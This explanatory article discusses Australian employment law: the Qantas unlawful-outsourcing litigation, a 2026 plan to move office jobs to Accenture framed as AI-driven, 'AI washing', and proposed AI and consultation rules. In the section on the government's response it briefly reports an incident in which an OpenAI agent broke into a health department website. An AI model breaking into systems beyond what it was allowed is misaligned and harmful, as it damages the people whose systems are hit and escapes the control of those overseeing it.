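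On 25 August 2020, with most of its fleet grounded by the pandemic, Qantas announced that it was considering outsourcing ground operations at 11 airports. The work included baggage handling and aircraft cleaning, and the Transport Workers' Union covered most of it, according to an Australian Services Union notice to members. Qantas let the workers bid for their jobs against outside contractors. At the end of November it rejected their bid and chose the contractors.

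The Transport Workers' Union sued under section 340 of the Fair Work Act, which prohibits employers from taking action against employees because they have a workplace right, or to prevent them from using one. Workplace rights include bargaining for a new agreement and, at the proper stage of bargaining, going on strike. The ground staff were due to bargain in 2021, and the union argued that Qantas had outsourced their jobs in 2020 partly to prevent them from striking.

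Two features of the Act make such a claim easier to win than it sounds. Under section 361, the employer is presumed to have acted for the prohibited reason unless it proves otherwise. Under section 360, it is enough that the prohibited reason was one of the employer's reasons, even if it wasn't the main one.

In July 2021, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court accepted that Qantas had sound commercial reasons for outsourcing, because it expected to save a lot of money when it had very little income. But Qantas lost the case because Andrew David, the executive who made the decision, did not persuade Lee that avoiding industrial action in 2021 had played no part in it. Lee later refused to order Qantas to give the workers their jobs back.

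Qantas appealed and lost again in 2022. It then told the High Court that the law protected only rights that workers already had, and that these workers could not yet lawfully strike when Qantas made its decision. The High Court unanimously rejected this argument in September 2023, so an employer that acts in November to stop people from striking the next year is preventing them from using a workplace right.

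In October 2024, Lee found that Qantas would have outsourced the jobs lawfully within about a year anyway, so he limited compensation for lost pay to that period. This is probably the clearest sign that outsourcing was not in itself unlawful. Qantas could have given the work to the same contractors a little later, without the prohibited reason, and owed the workers only the usual redundancy pay.

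Two months later, Qantas and the union agreed on a A$120 million compensation fund, or about A$66,000 each if divided equally among about 1,820 workers. In August 2025 Lee added a A$90 million penalty, about three-quarters of the maximum, and ordered Qantas to pay A$50 million of it to the union that had brought the case. He wanted the penalty to be too large for a company to treat as a cost of doing business. He also doubted how sorry Qantas was, and criticised it for not having Hudson, who was chief financial officer when it outsourced the jobs, give evidence.

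### What a similar claim would need now

The ASU would have to connect the Accenture deal to a right that its members have or were going to use. An internal message that the move would "get us out of the next pay round" would be very strong evidence. Moving a unionised team while leaving a similar non-union team in Sydney could also suggest such a connection. Lower wages in India would not be enough, because saving money is a lawful reason to move the work.

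| | Ground staff, 2020 | Office staff, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes over the work | Contractors at Australian airports | Accenture, mostly in India |
| Reasons Qantas gave | Lower costs during the pandemic | The pace of AI, old software and efficiency |
| Pay bargaining | Due to begin soon | Finished in January 2026 |
| Prohibited reason | Qantas failed to disprove one | No public evidence of one |

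In 2020 a strike was a realistic prospect within months. In 2026 Qantas had less to fear from its office staff in the short run, because they had settled a new agreement ten months before the announcement and workers can't lawfully strike until an agreement's nominal term has ended. But the union had asked for protection from AI during those negotiations, and it could argue that Qantas wanted the jobs gone before the union could ask again. After the High Court's ruling, that argument would not fail just because the next round of bargaining was some way off, but it would still need evidence, and so far there is none.

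If the union brought a credible claim, Qantas would bear the burden of proof, and the people who approved the deal would probably have to explain their reasons in court. Hudson's account of AI could then become a legal problem. She might testify that the pace of AI drove the decision when the board papers discussed almost nothing except wages. Neither reason is unlawful, but a judge who stopped believing her about AI might also stop believing her about the union, and Qantas needs to be believed to win. Companies can reduce this risk by giving the same reasons in public as in their board papers.

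But the union can't sue just to see those papers. Each side normally pays its own costs in these cases, but a court can order a party that sues without reasonable cause to pay the other side's costs.

### Would a misleading explanation about AI break the law?

Probably not by itself. Hudson's explanation was also incomplete, not false, which makes it harder to attack.

Three laws come closest to prohibiting AI washing. One is the Fair Work Act, which prohibits employers from knowingly or recklessly misleading people about their workplace rights. An airline would break this rule if it told Helen that AI had replaced her and that she therefore had no right to consultation. It probably wouldn't break the rule by only telling her that AI had replaced her when Ravi had, because that misstates the cause of her job loss, not her rights. The disputed August assurance has the same problem, and a statement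 that there is "no plan" is also hard to enforce as a promise.

Australian consumer law has a much broader ban on misleading conduct, but it covers only conduct "in trade or commerce". A building worker tried to use the ban after he fell down an air-conditioning shaft, saying his foreman had misled him about how securely a grate was fixed. In 1990 the High Court held that he could not, because the foreman's remark was internal to the business. An email to staff about a restructure looks similar, but a public statement meant to impress customers might be treated differently.

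Company law protects investors. If a listed company told the share market that AI would save it A$70 million a year, when its managers knew the savings would come from lower wages, the regulator might investigate. The difference would matter to investors because a company that can automate one department may soon automate others. Qantas has not published a savings figure for the Accenture deal, so it has said little about savings that could mislead anyone.

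The consultation duty may be the most practical route. If the airline tells accounts staff that software will take over their work, they will suggest retraining or a slower introduction, but if it says the aim is to pay lower wages, they might offer to accept fewer staff if the team stays in Sydney. An employer that gives the wrong explanation has arguably not consulted them about the real change, and Helen could then say that her redundancy wasn't genuine. This argument would be fairly new, and she would need documents to support it, but if it succeeded, AI washing could cost the employer money.

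### The government's response

Qantas announced the cuts on the day Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was at Parliament House presenting the government's response to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into a health department website. Asked about Qantas, he said AI "represents an enormous opportunity and a major economic issue", according to Jose and Chen. A government spokesperson said the government expected workers to see the benefits of new technologies, and that employers should invest in training people to use AI.

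Neither comment criticised Qantas or mentioned India. The remark about training doesn't suit the case well, since teaching Helen to use AI won't help her keep a job that her employer is moving to Bengaluru. Prime Minister Albanese had set a higher standard in his July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, when he said the government wanted AI "to support and create good jobs, not replace them".

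The government has one unusual power over Qantas. The Qantas Sale Act, which Parliament passed in 1992 before privatising the airline, requires Qantas to keep its main operational centre in Australia. The test compares all the Australian facilities Qantas uses for international flights, including administration, maintenance and flight operations, with those in any other single country. Moving 850 office jobs falls far short of breaching this requirement while the aircraft, crews and engineers are still based in Australia.

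#### The planned AI regulator

At the same press conference, Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government* (2026) reports that the regulator will enforce standards for "frontier" AI companies, which build the most advanced models. These companies will have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks and quickly tell the government when a model misbehaves. The government had not yet set the fines. After meeting state leaders, Albanese said in *Press conference* that the Commonwealth would pass national AI laws early in the new year.

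A regulator with these duties could fine OpenAI for a rogue AI agent, but it would have no obvious role when an airline hires a consulting firm to pay its invoices.

Unions hope for more. The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* cited the Qantas cuts, announced the same morning, as a reason the new laws were vital, and complained of big companies using AI "to cut jobs, intensify work, and degrade job quality". But the ACTU's secretary, Melissa Donnelly, feared that AI was only a cover for the cuts. If it is, regulating AI won't save those jobs.

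#### What unions told Parliament

Donnelly gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence just before the announcement. Sugue (2026) reports in *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* that she said existing rules did not adequately protect workers from job losses, surveillance, or employers using their work to train AI without proper consent. She asked for a regulator that could enforce labour protections as well as oversee AI at work, a much wider role than the one Albanese described.

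*Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout* (McNamara, 2026) reported in October that the ASU had already told the same committee that employers should be more open about the changes they expect AI to bring. If the law had required this in August, Qantas might have had to tell the union about Project iQ before the newspapers did.

The committee's final report came out about two weeks after the Qantas announcement. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, it made more than 40 recommendations, including that the government encourage earlier and genuine consultation before an AI tool goes live in a workplace. The committee had heard that staff often felt management was imposing AI on them. The recommendations are not law, and this one asks the government only to encourage consultation.

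The recommendation would also have done little for the people at Mascot. Qantas plans to introduce AI after the work has moved, so most of the tools may go live in Accenture's offices in India a year or two after Helen has left, when there would be nobody in Sydney to consult.

### Employers' objections to stronger rules

Business is likely to respond as it did to an earlier inquiry. In 2025 a House of Representatives committee recommended that employers consult workers before, during and after introducing new technology. InnovationAus' *Committee calls for sweeping changes to workplace AI rules* reports that the business lobby attacked the findings and warned that some changes would increase "union power by stifling innovation". In its March 2026 reply, coordinated by the federal workplace department (DEWR), the government promised to keep supporting "responsible adoption" of new technology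 with fairness and inclusion.

Big companies would rather set their own standards. The Business Council of Australia's *Business Council launches guide to help businesses adopt AI responsibly* presents a voluntary guide with examples from its members and says businesses should take responsibility for adopting AI well. A good employer may find the guide useful, but employees can't take an employer to the Commission for ignoring it.

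Employers can also say that they already have to consult. Amanda Junkeer, a partner at the law firm Gadens, points out in AHRI's *How could Australia’s new national AI framework impact employers?* that awards and agreements covering much of the workforce require consultation on major change, which can include technology. She adds that a rule naming AI would bring unions in "when the changes are first being conceptualised". Unions want to be involved that early, but the prospect worries employers. If a company has to discuss every idea at that stage, it may frighten people about plans it later drops, and it will have a harder time bargaining with suppliers who can learn its intentions from the press.

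This worry is reasonable, but the Qantas plan leaked anyway. Earlier consultation could hardly have made staff more anxious, and it might have given the union time to make a proposal before Qantas signed.

Unions can bargain for protection from AI without waiting for Parliament. According to the law firm HWL Ebsworth, Australia has no AI-specific legislation, and the most immediate enforceable rules are coming from enterprise agreements and the courts. In its next pay round, the ASU could ask for a clause requiring Qantas to consult before it signs an outsourcing contract. The union asked for protection from AI in the last round and didn't get it, according to Angus McFarland. It would therefore probably have to give up some pay in return for the clause, or be prepared to strike.

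If a statute or an agreement requires employers to consult earlier when AI is the reason for a cut, some will stop mentioning AI. Hudson could have announced the same deal as a plan to simplify the back office, and the extra duty might never have applied. A rule covering any plan to remove, say, 100 jobs would avoid this problem, because nobody would have to decide first whether AI was the cause.
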